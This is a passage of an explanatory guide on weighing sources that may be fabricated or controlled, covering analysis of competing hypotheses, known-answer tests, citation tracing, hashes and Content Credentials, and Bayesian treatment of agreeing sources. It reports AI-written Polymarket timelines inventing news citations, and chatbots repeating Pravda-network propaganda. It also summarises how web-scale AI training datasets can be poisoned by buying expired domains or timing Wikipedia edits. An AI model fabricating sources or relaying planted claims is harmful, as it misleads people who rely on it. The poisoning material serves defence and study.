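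The opposite mistake is to see deception everywhere. Deception is an attractive explanation because it makes accidents and blunders look planned. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem, which he made to seek peace, was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack.

### Experiments on structured analysis and lie detection

Heuer's remedy was to make analysts compare several explanations, and he later developed this into a technique called *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH). The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst discards items that fit every explanation and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

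Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested this in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. Fifty intelligence analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictitious tribes, using evidence from which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. Half had just been trained in ACH and used it, while the others worked as they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate than the other group's.

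Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts helped much more, cutting the mean error by 61%. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, found that analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The two papers share authors and appear to describe the same analysts, so they are closer to one test than two.

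Nobody in this task was trying to deceive the analysts. When someone is, ACH has a further weakness, because no evidence can count against a vague hypothesis of deception. The CIA had this problem with Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector it suspected of being a plant. Analysts can reduce the problem by specifying what the deceiver wants and what he would have to do to get it.

One can also question the source in person and judge whether he is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies in which a total of 24,483 judges decided, without special equipment, whether people were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths, and professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else. A judgment that the source is lying therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47/0.39,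 or 1.2, and would raise a 20% probability that he is controlled to only 23%. Most of the lies were told in laboratories with little at stake, but that is a weak reason to trust one's instincts elsewhere.

There is less direct evidence about the deception checklist. Reid (2016), in *A Holistic, Risk, and Futures Based Approach to Deception*, notes that work on military deception has concentrated on how to carry it out and has rarely considered the target's perspective. He checked his model of detection by interviewing 19 specialists, so the evidence for it is expert opinion rather than a measure of how often specialists detect deception.

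These results support using a checklist to find things to check and to record the answers, but not treating the number of "yes" answers as a probability. Several people should estimate the control probability separately before discussing it, then average their estimates.

### Known-answer tests

A checker who already knows some of the answers learns more from a source's answers than from the source's manner. In a known-answer test, the checker hides questions with known answers among real ones. The test questions should be as difficult as the real ones and require the access that the source claims to have. The checker sets the pass mark beforehand and does not tell the source which answers were wrong, since that would show a fabricator what to fix.

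Suppose a newsletter claims to have a contact inside the regulator. The forecaster has obtained unpublished records of ten past decisions and asks the newsletter about them along with the questions that matter. A fabricator whose guesses are right 60% of the time gets all ten right only about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). But a genuine contact who is right 90% of the time gets all ten only 35% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would reject most genuine contacts.

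If a test requires at least eight correct answers out of ten, 93% of genuine contacts pass, but so do 17% of fabricators. If it requires at least sixteen out of twenty, 96% of genuine contacts and 5% of fabricators pass. These figures assume that each answer is independent. A fabricator working from one good reference book may correctly answer every question the book covers, so the questions should come from different subjects.

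A controlled source that tells the truth about everything checkable always passes. Suppose that the forecaster thought the newsletter's contact was probably genuine, and the contact then gets all ten right:

| | Genuine | Fabricated | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Chance of ten correct answers | 35% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Probability after ten correct answers | 82.6% | 0.5% | 16.9% |

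The test has almost ruled out fabrication, but it has more than tripled the probability that the source is controlled, because honest people make mistakes. A careful controller would add a few errors, and then the test could not distinguish his source from a genuine one.

Random checks usually miss a poisoned source. If someone has planted one article in an archive of 10,000, checking 100 at random finds it only 1% of the time, so the forecaster has to check the articles that bear on the question.

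The checker's known answers must also be correct. The CIA was so sure that Nosenko was false that it judged other sources by whether they supported him. Yuriy Loginov, a KGB officer who had volunteered to the CIA in 1961, did support him. Loginov had also supplied a top secret training manual on recruiting Americans. The CIA used the manual to improve security abroad but decided that the KGB had sacrificed it to make Loginov believable. It had him arrested in South Africa and encouraged a prisoner exchange that would send him back. He resisted for four hours at the exchange point in July 1969, and the KGB may later have executed him. In Clark's transcript, Heuer finds every reason to believe that Loginov was genuine.

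### Tests that a controlled source can fail

A controller has to guess which facts the other side can check, and he can guess wrong, as Pujol did with his convoys. If a controlled source lies on 20% of important questions and the checker secretly knows the answers to five of them, the chance of catching at least one lie is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The checker must keep those answers secret and should save them for important questions.

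The checker can also ask how much the controller would lose by letting a source reveal true information. Golitsyn had said in general terms that the KGB had bugged the American embassy in Moscow. Nosenko specified which offices were bugged and where the microphones were, which persuaded the State Department to tear out walls. It found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working. The KGB would have given those away only for something it wanted very badly.

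If a source gives away information that an opponent would want to protect, that is good evidence that the opponent doesn't control the source. This evidence is weakest when the stakes are highest, because an opponent may then sacrifice almost anything. Failing to provide such information doesn't show that a source is controlled, since a genuine source may have nothing valuable to give. Those who believed in the KGB plot explained this kind of evidence away by assuming that each new sacrifice protected something even bigger. The checker should therefore write down in advance what would be too much for the opponent to give away.

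Heuer recommends making predictions for the same reason, though he says that intelligence analysts seldom do it. Suppose the forecaster writes that the company has a 60% chance of disclosing an investigation in its next quarterly report if the investigation is real, and a 2% chance if it is not. If the report doesn't mention one, the odds of an investigation are multiplied by 0.40/0.98, or about 0.4. A forecast of 37% drops to 19%, and the person who planted the article can do little to prevent this unless he also controls what the company reports.

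## Tracing a claim to its origin

A forecaster has to find out who a source is before asking about its motives and record, because a claim may not have started on the website that carries it. In the regulator example, the little-known site may have taken its story from an anonymous post by a trader who had bet against the company. The trader's motives would then matter more than the site's. Tracing a claim means following it back, one link at a time, to the person or instrument that first observed the event.

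### The tracing procedure

1. Write down the exact claim, its date, and who supposedly made it. A careless writer can turn "the regulator has asked the company for documents" into "the regulator has opened an investigation".
2. Open each citation, read the page it leads to, and do the same with that page's citations until they run out.
3. Ask who made the first observation, and how.
4. Check when the item first existed. A publisher can print any date on a page, but a copy in a public web archive shows that the page existed by the day the archive captured it.
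5. Save a copy of every page, with its address and the time, because pages change and disappear.
6. List the links that remain unconfirmed, with the reason for each.

Errors build up as a claim is repeated. If four writers in turn each have a 90% chance of passing it on accurately, it reaches the reader intact only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and the last version may sound as confident as the first. Ten articles that copied the same post also trace back to only one observation.

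Many claims trace back to an anonymous source or a deleted page. That doesn't make them false, but the forecaster shouldn't trust them more just because a respectable outlet repeated them. If the story about the regulator goes back to an anonymous post, the forecaster needs to estimate how often such posts appear when there is no investigation.

### The citations in Polymarket's timelines

Polymarket shows AI-written news timelines beside some of its markets. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University downloaded the timelines of all 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake, over 65,000 entries in total. It found references to many news stories that did not exist, according to CJR's *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026).

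One entry reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028 and cited the Associated Press. She had not announced a run, and the link led to a missing page. An entry dated six weeks later said that a fundraising shortfall had cut her market price by 40%. It also cited the AP, with a link that misspelled her name.

A dead link is weak evidence that an article was invented, because publishers move and delete genuine articles. The Tow Center therefore sent the AP a list of 353 addresses from the timelines, and a spokesperson confirmed that none belonged to an AP story. She said AP article addresses contain an item ID, which these lacked. A fabricator who knew this could add a plausible ID, so asking the publisher is a better test than checking the address's format.

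Almost a third of the markets with timeline entries had false AP links, mostly in markets on elections. These figures don't give an error rate for the timelines, because the 353 addresses include only purported AP links and the Tow Center looked only at large markets.

Some of the links worked but led to a different outlet from the one named. A citation labelled Reuters led to a local sports radio station, and one labelled CNN led to a community news site in Madison, Wisconsin. The linked story may still be true, but the reader has to judge it by the outlet that published it.

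The most instructive case is an entry of 23 May, which said that the Financial Times had reported a deal between the United States and Iran. The table applies the procedure to this entry, using the Tow Center's findings.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Write the exact claim | There are two claims: that the countries had reached a deal, and that the Financial Times had reported it |
| Follow the citation | The link goes to Pravda Trump, a site in a pro-Russian network |
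| Find the original report | The Financial Times had written that day that the countries were "edging closer" to an agreement |
| Ask who observed it | President Trump put the odds at 50/50, so he is a first-hand source for his own estimate, though he also had reasons to influence the talks |
| List what remains unconfirmed | How Pravda Trump's version got into the timeline |

A forecaster who trusted the label would have thought the deal was done. The Tow Center believes the summary repeated Pravda Trump's distortion of the original article. It used the page's code to trace the search results to Linkup, a company that sells web search to AI developers, but could not tell whether Linkup or Polymarket had produced the summaries. Neither company answered its questions. The timelines cited the same pro-Russian network more than a thousand times, and dozens of those links carried the names of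 other outlets, such as Reuters and the Wall Street Journal.

The timelines also contained contradictions that a reader could have caught without opening a link. In the timelines, Josh Shapiro lost his re-election bid in July 2025 and won it that September, although the election was not until November 2026. But many entries also offered an explanation for a real movement in the market price, so a reader who checked the price chart would have found that it agreed with the invented story.

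Polymarket labels the summaries experimental and says they play no part in settling its markets. CJR gives no evidence that anyone at the company meant to deceive people. Tracing a citation works the same way whether a person or a language model invented it, because in both cases the cited article does not exist.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Following links shows where a claim came from, but not whether somebody altered a file on the way. Three cryptographic tools help with that.

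A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 function gives 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single comma gives a completely different string. The publisher records the hash of the original file, and anyone who later receives a copy can calculate its hash and compare the two. If they match, the file has not changed since the publisher calculated the hash, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The reader needs to get the publisher's hash from somewhere an attacker can't reach, because an attacker who can change a web page can replace both a file and a hash posted there.

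A hash doesn't show who produced the file, but a *digital signature* can help. The author creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The author then signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that key and that file. The check shows only that the signer had the private key, which could have been stolen. To show whose key it is, an organization called a certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to a name. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to identify websites.

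Signers can set their own clocks to any date, so a *trusted timestamp* comes from a separate time-stamping authority. The signer sends the file's hash to the authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. This proves that the file existed by then, but the file may be much older. It also doesn't prove that the signer timestamped only that file. A tipster can timestamp ten different predictions and later show only the one that came true.

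A forecaster who saves an article, hashes it and has the hash timestamped can later prove that the saved copy hasn't changed since then, but not that the website published those words, since the forecaster could have edited the page before hashing it. An independent archive's copy is better evidence of publication.

### Content Credentials

*Content Credentials* combine these tools in a record that travels with a photograph, video or document. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, OpenAI and the BBC. Under the standard (C2PA, 2025), a camera or editing program writes a set of statements, which must include what it did to the file (such as "created" or "edited") and a hash that ties the record to that file. It then signs the record. A program that edits the file later can add its own record and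 list the earlier version as an "ingredient", so a reader can trace the file's history back.

Anyone can upload a file to a free checking site. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a "valid" result means nobody has altered the file or its record since it was signed, but the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's Trust List.

"Trusted" usually means that an approved product signed the record, though readers could easily take it to mean that a news organisation stands behind the picture. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, explains that a publisher has to add its identity separately, with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, but doesn't judge the quality or truth of what they publish.

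The trail may also stop at the publisher. Camera records can reveal where a photographer was, which may endanger the photographer or a source. The standard lets publishers redact such details, but few tools support this well yet. IPTC therefore recommends that publishers delete all earlier records and sign a new one containing only what they are willing to confirm. Safety is a good reason to remove the earlier records, but readers must then rely on the publisher for everything that happened before the new one was signed.

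C2PA began formally testing products in June 2025. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and over 120 more companies had expressed interest. C2PA also claims more than 6,000 members and affiliates with "live applications" of the standard, but that is a much looser count. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that support it, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcasts. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach credentials to images that their AI tools produce. The standard also covers text, but nearly all the uses IPTC lists involve pictures or video, so it is little help to a forecaster who mostly reads articles.

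Even a "trusted" camera record can be false. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* announced that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to meet the programme's strictest security requirements. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image that C2PA's checks accept as an unedited photograph from the Pixel camera app.

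### When the record is missing

Most people see pictures on social media, and the platforms often remove the record of their origin. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a test using a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The video carried credentials marking it as AI-generated, and all eight platforms stripped them. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, and they had to click on the description to see the notice.

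Platforms can read the record when someone uploads a file and show a label instead. The publication Indicator tested this in October 2025 with 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. In Indicator's second test, in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos, every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

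Platforms miss some AI-generated images partly because AI companies mark their output in different ways. IPTC notes that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but not Google's, and that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. A label also doesn't let anyone examine the credentials behind it. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" symbol on images that arrive with valid credentials, but strips the credentials from the copy users can download.

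Ordinary copying has the same effect. A writer for The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept a video's credentials, while right-clicking the video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. Screenshots lose them too. A forecaster should therefore try to get the original file from whoever first posted it.

A lost record is sometimes recoverable if its maker stored a copy in a database. The program can hide an identifier in the image (a *watermark*) or calculate a *fingerprint* from how the image looks. Unlike a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint is meant to stay nearly the same when someone crops or resizes the image. Both methods produce false matches and miss real ones, so C2PA recommends that a person review any record found through a fingerprint.

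Missing credentials are currently almost no evidence that a file is fake, although C2PA advises people to treat such files cautiously. Suppose that 2% of genuine news photographs reach the forecaster with credentials intact and no fakes do. A photograph without credentials then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/1, which barely changes the odds that it is genuine. If 60% of genuine photographs kept their credentials, the ratio would fall to 0.4, and missing credentials would cut those odds by more than half.

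### Lineage records for datasets

Datasets need a similar history. A *lineage record* lists where the data came from, who collected them and when, what anyone changed afterwards, and the hash of each version. In the regulator example, the record for the spreadsheet of past investigations might show that an analyst copied 400 cases from the public register on 3 March and removed 12 duplicates, along with the file's hash before and after the removal. The forecaster could then repeat the work. Checking rows at random would probably miss a single altered row, but the alteration would change the file's hash.

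Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so someone can change their contents after they have been reviewed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines ten such image datasets for training AI models. The maintainers published addresses and captions, partly for copyright and storage reasons, and users downloaded the images themselves. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address without changing the list.

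In 2023, $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million images. To test whether so few images could do damage, researchers replaced 1,000 images (about 0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. This made the model misclassify their target picture in 60% of attempts.

They also bought several expired names from each list and counted the requests for images. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only error messages. They checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack and found none.

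The remedy was to publish a SHA-256 hash of every image, so that a download program could discard any image that had changed. By the time Carlini and colleagues revised their paper, six of the ten datasets had hashes, and the most popular download program had an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had none.

Hash checks can reject usable images, because many images change for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Requiring an exact match would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

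A hash is also useless if it covers the wrong thing or nobody checks it. One LAION release had hashes of the addresses and captions but not of the images. Two older collections of faces had image hashes, but nearly all the download programs didn't check them. A hash made after the tampering doesn't help either, because it will match the tampered version. One dataset took almost a year to collect, and on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already at expired addresses that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

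Saving whole files instead of a list of addresses protects against later changes to the pages, but it can preserve a false entry. Wikipedia publishes full copies of the encyclopedia for download, and the copying program visited articles in a predictable order. Someone could insert a false statement just before the program copied an article, and the statement would remain in the copy even if an editor removed it minutes later. Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, though they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep the real figure well below that. A forecaster who uses a saved copy can check important passages against the article's later edit history.

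### Accurate records of false statements

A claim can be false even if its provenance record is perfect. C2PA states that Content Credentials verify only that the information in them is intact and comes from a recognised signer, not that it is true. A camera can sign a photograph of a staged scene. Median Strategies interviewed no one for its Los Angeles poll, but it could have signed and timestamped the poll, and every copy would have passed the checks.

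Signatures are good for detecting impersonation. If the regulator signs its letters, a missing or invalid signature could expose a forged one. Signatures would not expose an informant who invents a story and signs it with his own key.

Knowing who made a claim is still useful, because the forecaster can look into that person's access, motives and record. AI forecasters, however, tend to disregard labels that identify the publisher. Suppose the article about the regulator traces back to a post with a valid signature from a trader who has bet against the company. The signature leaves little doubt that the trader wrote the post, but the trader's bet is a reason to believe it less.

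## Working out what agreement between sources is worth

A forecaster who traces five articles to one anonymous post can count them as one source. Often the forecaster can't trace the reports that far, and so can't tell whether one person is behind several that agree. The weight their agreement deserves then depends on how likely an adversary is to control the sources, and on whether the same adversary could control all of them.

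### One report from a source that may be controlled

Suppose an honest source reports an investigation with probability *a* if there is one and *b* if there isn't. Let *d* be the control probability, and assume a controlled source reports an investigation either way.

If there is an investigation, the report can come about in two ways. The source may be honest and get it right, which has probability (1 − d)a, or it may be controlled, which has probability d. If there is no investigation, an honest source reports one by mistake with probability (1 − d)b, and the controlled source again adds d. Dividing the first total by the second gives:

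likelihood ratio = ((1 − d)a + d) / ((1 − d)b + d)

Suppose a source reports 95% of real investigations and has a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. If nobody could control the source, the likelihood ratio of a report would be 0.95/0.05, or 19. If there is a 10% chance that someone controls it and makes it report the investigation whether or not it exists, the ratio falls to 0.955/0.145, or about 6.6.

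### More reports from the same source

The source may go on to publish a second and a third article, one about a letter from the regulator and one about interviews with staff. If an honest source could be wrong about each of these separately, then for *n* reports *a* and *b* become *a*ⁿ and *b*ⁿ. A controlled source supports the claim every time, so *d* stays as it is:

likelihood ratio = ((1 − d)aⁿ + d) / ((1 − d)bⁿ + d)

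The table uses the same numbers as before and starts from the 10% base rate in the regulator example.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| One report, control impossible | 19 | 68% |
| One report, 10% control probability | 6.6 | 42% |
| Three reports from that source | 8.7 | 49% |
| Two sources under one possible controller | 8.9 | 50% |
| Two sources, each separately controllable | 43 | 83% |
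| Three reports, control impossible | 6,859 | 99.9% |

The ratio can't exceed 1/*d*, which is 10 here, however many reports the source publishes. The numerator is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the denominator is at least *d*, because a controlled source would have published the same reports even if the investigation didn't exist. A forecaster who starts at 10% therefore can't get past 53% on this source alone. Reaching 95% would take a ratio of 171, which requires a control probability below 0.6%.

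A second source helps much more if a different adversary would have to control it. The two sources' ratios then multiply, giving 6.6 × 6.6, or 43. If one adversary would control both or neither, the second source is worth no more than a second report from the first, and the ratio is 8.9. This was true of the Abwehr's agents in Britain, who kept confirming one another.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

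The figure of 43 holds only if the two sources are independent. Suppose an adversary still has a 10% chance of controlling each source, but part of that 10% is the chance that a single adversary controls both.

| Chance that one adversary controls both | Likelihood ratio of two reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 43 |
| 1% | 32 |
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 8.9 |

Even a small chance that one party controls both sources greatly reduces what their agreement is worth, because that worth can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of common control, whatever *a* and *b* are. This chance therefore deserves more thought than the exact values of *a* and *b*, which the forecaster is mostly guessing.

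A controller may not care about this particular claim. If he pushes it only half the time, one report has a ratio of 9.5 and the ceiling doubles to 20. He may also push the claim only when it is false and keep quiet when it is true, which lowers the ratio for one report to 5.9.

The control probability may depend on whether the claim is true, since someone who wants people to believe in an investigation has more reason to plant stories when there isn't one. This makes less difference than one might expect, because the ratio is still 6.6 if the control probability is 10% when the claim is false and zero when it is true. The forecaster should therefore estimate how likely control would be if the claim were false.

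The calculation also assumes that honest sources make mistakes independently. But if all three articles rely on one confused informant, they will be right or wrong together, and three reports provide no more evidence than one.

### Unanimous evidence that lowers confidence

In the example, the ratio peaks at 8.9 with two reports, then falls to 8.7 with three, 6.4 with ten and 1.7 with fifty. It falls because an honest source that is right 95% of the time has only an 8% chance of getting fifty reports in a row right, while a controlled source supports the claim all fifty times.

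In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) work this out for police line-ups. In the experiment they draw on, witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time when he was in the line-up, and 80% picked somebody when he wasn't. So in a line-up of six, an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being picked. They then suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks unlike the others, and that witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

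If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. On the same figures, it is only 52% if thirteen out of thirteen witnesses pick the suspect, but 98% if ten of the thirteen do. This is because a biased line-up is more than 1,000 times as likely as a fair one with a guilty suspect to produce thirteen picks out of thirteen, which outweighs the rarity of biased line-ups, but only about twice as likely to produce ten. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

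The 1% and 90% figures are assumptions, and bias in real line-ups can be slight as well as severe. But the general result needs only a rare fault that affects every witness. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant if all of them voted to condemn.

They also apply it to computers. Cryptographic software often has to check that a very large number is prime, using a test that a non-prime passes at most a quarter of the time. After 64 rounds, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be about 1 in 2¹²⁸. But over a month, there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a memory error makes the program accept every number. That chance is more than 2⁸⁰ times larger, and extra rounds don't reduce it. The remedy is memory that detects and corrects its own errors, just as a forecaster who has reached the ceiling has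 to lower the control probability instead of collecting more reports.

A forecaster can treat unanimity as suspicious only if dissent would have been visible. Thirty articles that support a claim aren't suspicious if they came from a search for that claim, because the search would have skipped articles that didn't mention it. Agreement is more suspicious among thirty experts who were all asked the same hard question. An adversary who knows that unanimity looks suspicious can add a few dissenters.

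### Finding copies by their mistakes

Most agreement between websites comes from one site copying another rather than from a common controller. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of falsehoods that can spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

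Independent sources seldom make the same mistake, because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. If two sites both give the correct date of a hearing, each may have looked it up. If both give 31 June, a date that doesn't exist, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third source.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this into an algorithm. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Italics mark the wrong entries.

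| Source | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| B | *Berkeley* | MSR | MSR | *AT&T* | Google |
| C | MIT | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |
| D | MIT | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |
| E | *MS* | *UWisc* | MSR | *BEA* | *UW* |

Sources D and E copied from C, and E made an extra mistake in copying. A simple majority vote is wrong about three of the five people, because each of C's errors gets three votes.

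The formula for the probability that two sources are dependent needs an error rate, the share of entries that a copier copies and the number of possible wrong answers. With illustrative values of 20%, 80% and 10, the odds that two sources are dependent change as follows:

- Each correct entry they share multiplies the odds by 1.2.
- Each wrong entry they share multiplies the odds by about 40.
- Each entry on which they differ multiplies the odds by 0.2.

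A and B share three correct entries and differ on two, which multiplies the odds that they are dependent by 0.07 (1.2³ × 0.2²). C and D share two correct entries and three wrong ones, which multiplies the odds that they are dependent by more than 90,000.

The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which entries are wrong. One needs the true values to find the copies, and one needs to discount the copies to find the true values. The algorithm gets around this by doing both repeatedly:

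1. Estimate the probability that each pair of sources is dependent, allowing for the possibility that any shared entry is true or false.
2. Count the votes for each entry. The first source has a full vote, and each later source has a vote equal to the probability that it didn't copy the entry from a source already counted.
3. Treat the entry with the most votes as true.
4. Estimate the dependence again using these answers, and repeat until the answers stop changing.

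For example, suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and a dependent source copies 80% of its entries. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 0.68 (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), and the third as 0.46 (0.68²), for a total of 2.14 votes.

On its first pass through the table, the algorithm estimates an 87% probability that A and B are dependent, because they agree on three people. For C, D and E, the probability is 99%. These estimates already give Google slightly more votes than UW as Halevy's employer, 1.3 to 1.24. The second pass takes into account which shared entries are probably wrong. This lowers the probability for A and B to 18% and widens Google's lead, to 1.85 votes against 1.25.

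This finds the right employer for four of the five people. It still gets Carey's employer wrong, because A and B disagree about him and have one vote each, while C and its copiers together have 1.25. A second version also gives more weight to sources that have mostly been right. Its estimate of A's accuracy rises from 52% to 97% over eleven rounds, and it finds the right employer for all five people.

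The discounting for copying has to start on the first pass. Otherwise a widely copied source wins the first vote, and its mistakes then count as truths that its copiers seem to have reached independently.

Forecasters can't always use the method as it stands. Dong and colleagues designed it for facts that seldom change, and they assume that an honest source is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. But some wrong answers are popular, and two sites that both list someone's previous employer may simply be out of date. When there are only two possible wrong answers instead of ten, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 8 instead of 40, so matching yes-or-no forecasts are weak evidence of copying. Comparing details such as misspelled names, odd figures and impossible dates works better.

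The method also detects copying much better than it detects common control. A site that copies only from accurate sources shares no mistakes with them. A careful adversary can also avoid shared mistakes by writing each article separately and giving each its own small errors, so a lack of shared mistakes shouldn't much lower the estimated chance of a common controller.

A forecaster can do a rough version of this calculation by hand. Suppose four articles report the investigation, and three of them contain the same impossible date. The forecaster treats those three as one report and gives it a control probability of 20%, for a ratio of 4. The fourth comes from a reporter who has seen the regulator's letter, so it gets a control probability of 2% and a ratio of about 14. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 55, which raises a 10% forecast to 86%. Counting all four articles separately, with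 a ratio of 19 each, would have given a combined ratio of more than 130,000.

### The Pravda network

Counting each website as a separate vote would be badly misleading for the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian news sites. Polymarket's timelines cited one of these sites, Pravda Trump. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has 150 sites, while the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a count of about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries. According to the rating company NewsGuard, the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024.

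Axios reports that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and produce no original content. According to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels and that its articles included translation errors. Such errors help identify copies.

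If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the network is controlled on some question, one report from it has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and the combined ratio for reports from all 150 sites can't exceed 1.11. The network does carry true stories, but the forecaster learns more from whoever published them first.

Few people seem to read these sites. Some get only about 1,000 visitors a month, according to NewsGuard figures reported by DW. In February 2025 a research group, the American Sunlight Project, suggested that the network was really aimed at AI models, and called this "LLM grooming". Its evidence was mostly indirect. In *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, the group recalls that it found the sites so awkward for human visitors that automated readers seemed the likelier audience.

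The articles could reach a chatbot through its training data or through retrieval. Some developers now filter the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model for European languages, reports that the model's developers removed the network's domains.

### Two audits with very different results

In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a Moscow-based "news" network 33% of the time. The audit used 15 claims that the network had spread (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

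UTS, DW, Lawfare and *TildeOpen LLM* all repeat the figure, but they are describing the same audit, so they don't provide further evidence for it. UTS also mentions a boast by John Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, that his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent" of the world's AI. That is close to NewsGuard's number, but he has good reason to exaggerate, and unless he measured it himself, it isn't a second measurement.

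A real second measurement produced much lower figures. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a site in the network. Four answers used such a site to support a falsehood.

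Some of the difference comes from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues asked ten specific questions and three based on well-known falsehoods that major outlets had already debunked. They took five of the ten from NewsGuard and wrote the other five about very specific claims that only the network seemed to have covered. All 34 citations of the network were in answers to the ten specific questions.

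The choice of questions can't fully explain the difference between the two audits. Of the 416 answers, 160 were to the five NewsGuard questions. Even if all 21 bad answers had been among those 160, the rate would have been 13%, still far below 33%. The two audits also tested different sets of chatbots, and some of the products may have changed in the weeks between them.

The two studies probably also scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard counted some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They also complain that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules, which makes the 33% hard to check.

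Their 5% figure is less precise than 416 answers might suggest. Asking a chatbot the same question eight times mostly produces the same answer, so the sample is closer to 13 questions put to four chatbots. A different set of 13 could easily have doubled or halved the figure. NewsGuard's result is imprecise for the same reason, since it rests on only 15 claims.

### Data voids and deliberate grooming

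Alyukov and colleagues think the bad answers came from *data voids*, subjects that reliable sources have hardly covered. A chatbot that searches for such a subject finds whatever has been published about it. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite the network on all kinds of questions, but they found such citations only on obscure ones.

This is good evidence that data voids matter, but weak evidence against grooming. A network that republishes everything would show up mainly in the gaps anyway, because elsewhere its pages compete with better ones. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone could target the gaps on purpose, but doubt that the Pravda network does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

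Forecasters don't need to settle this. Many of their questions are about small places, minor officials or events from the past few days, which few reliable articles may cover. On such questions, a planted article can do the same damage whether or not its publisher was thinking about chatbots, so the 5% is a poor guide to the risk.

### The latest measurements

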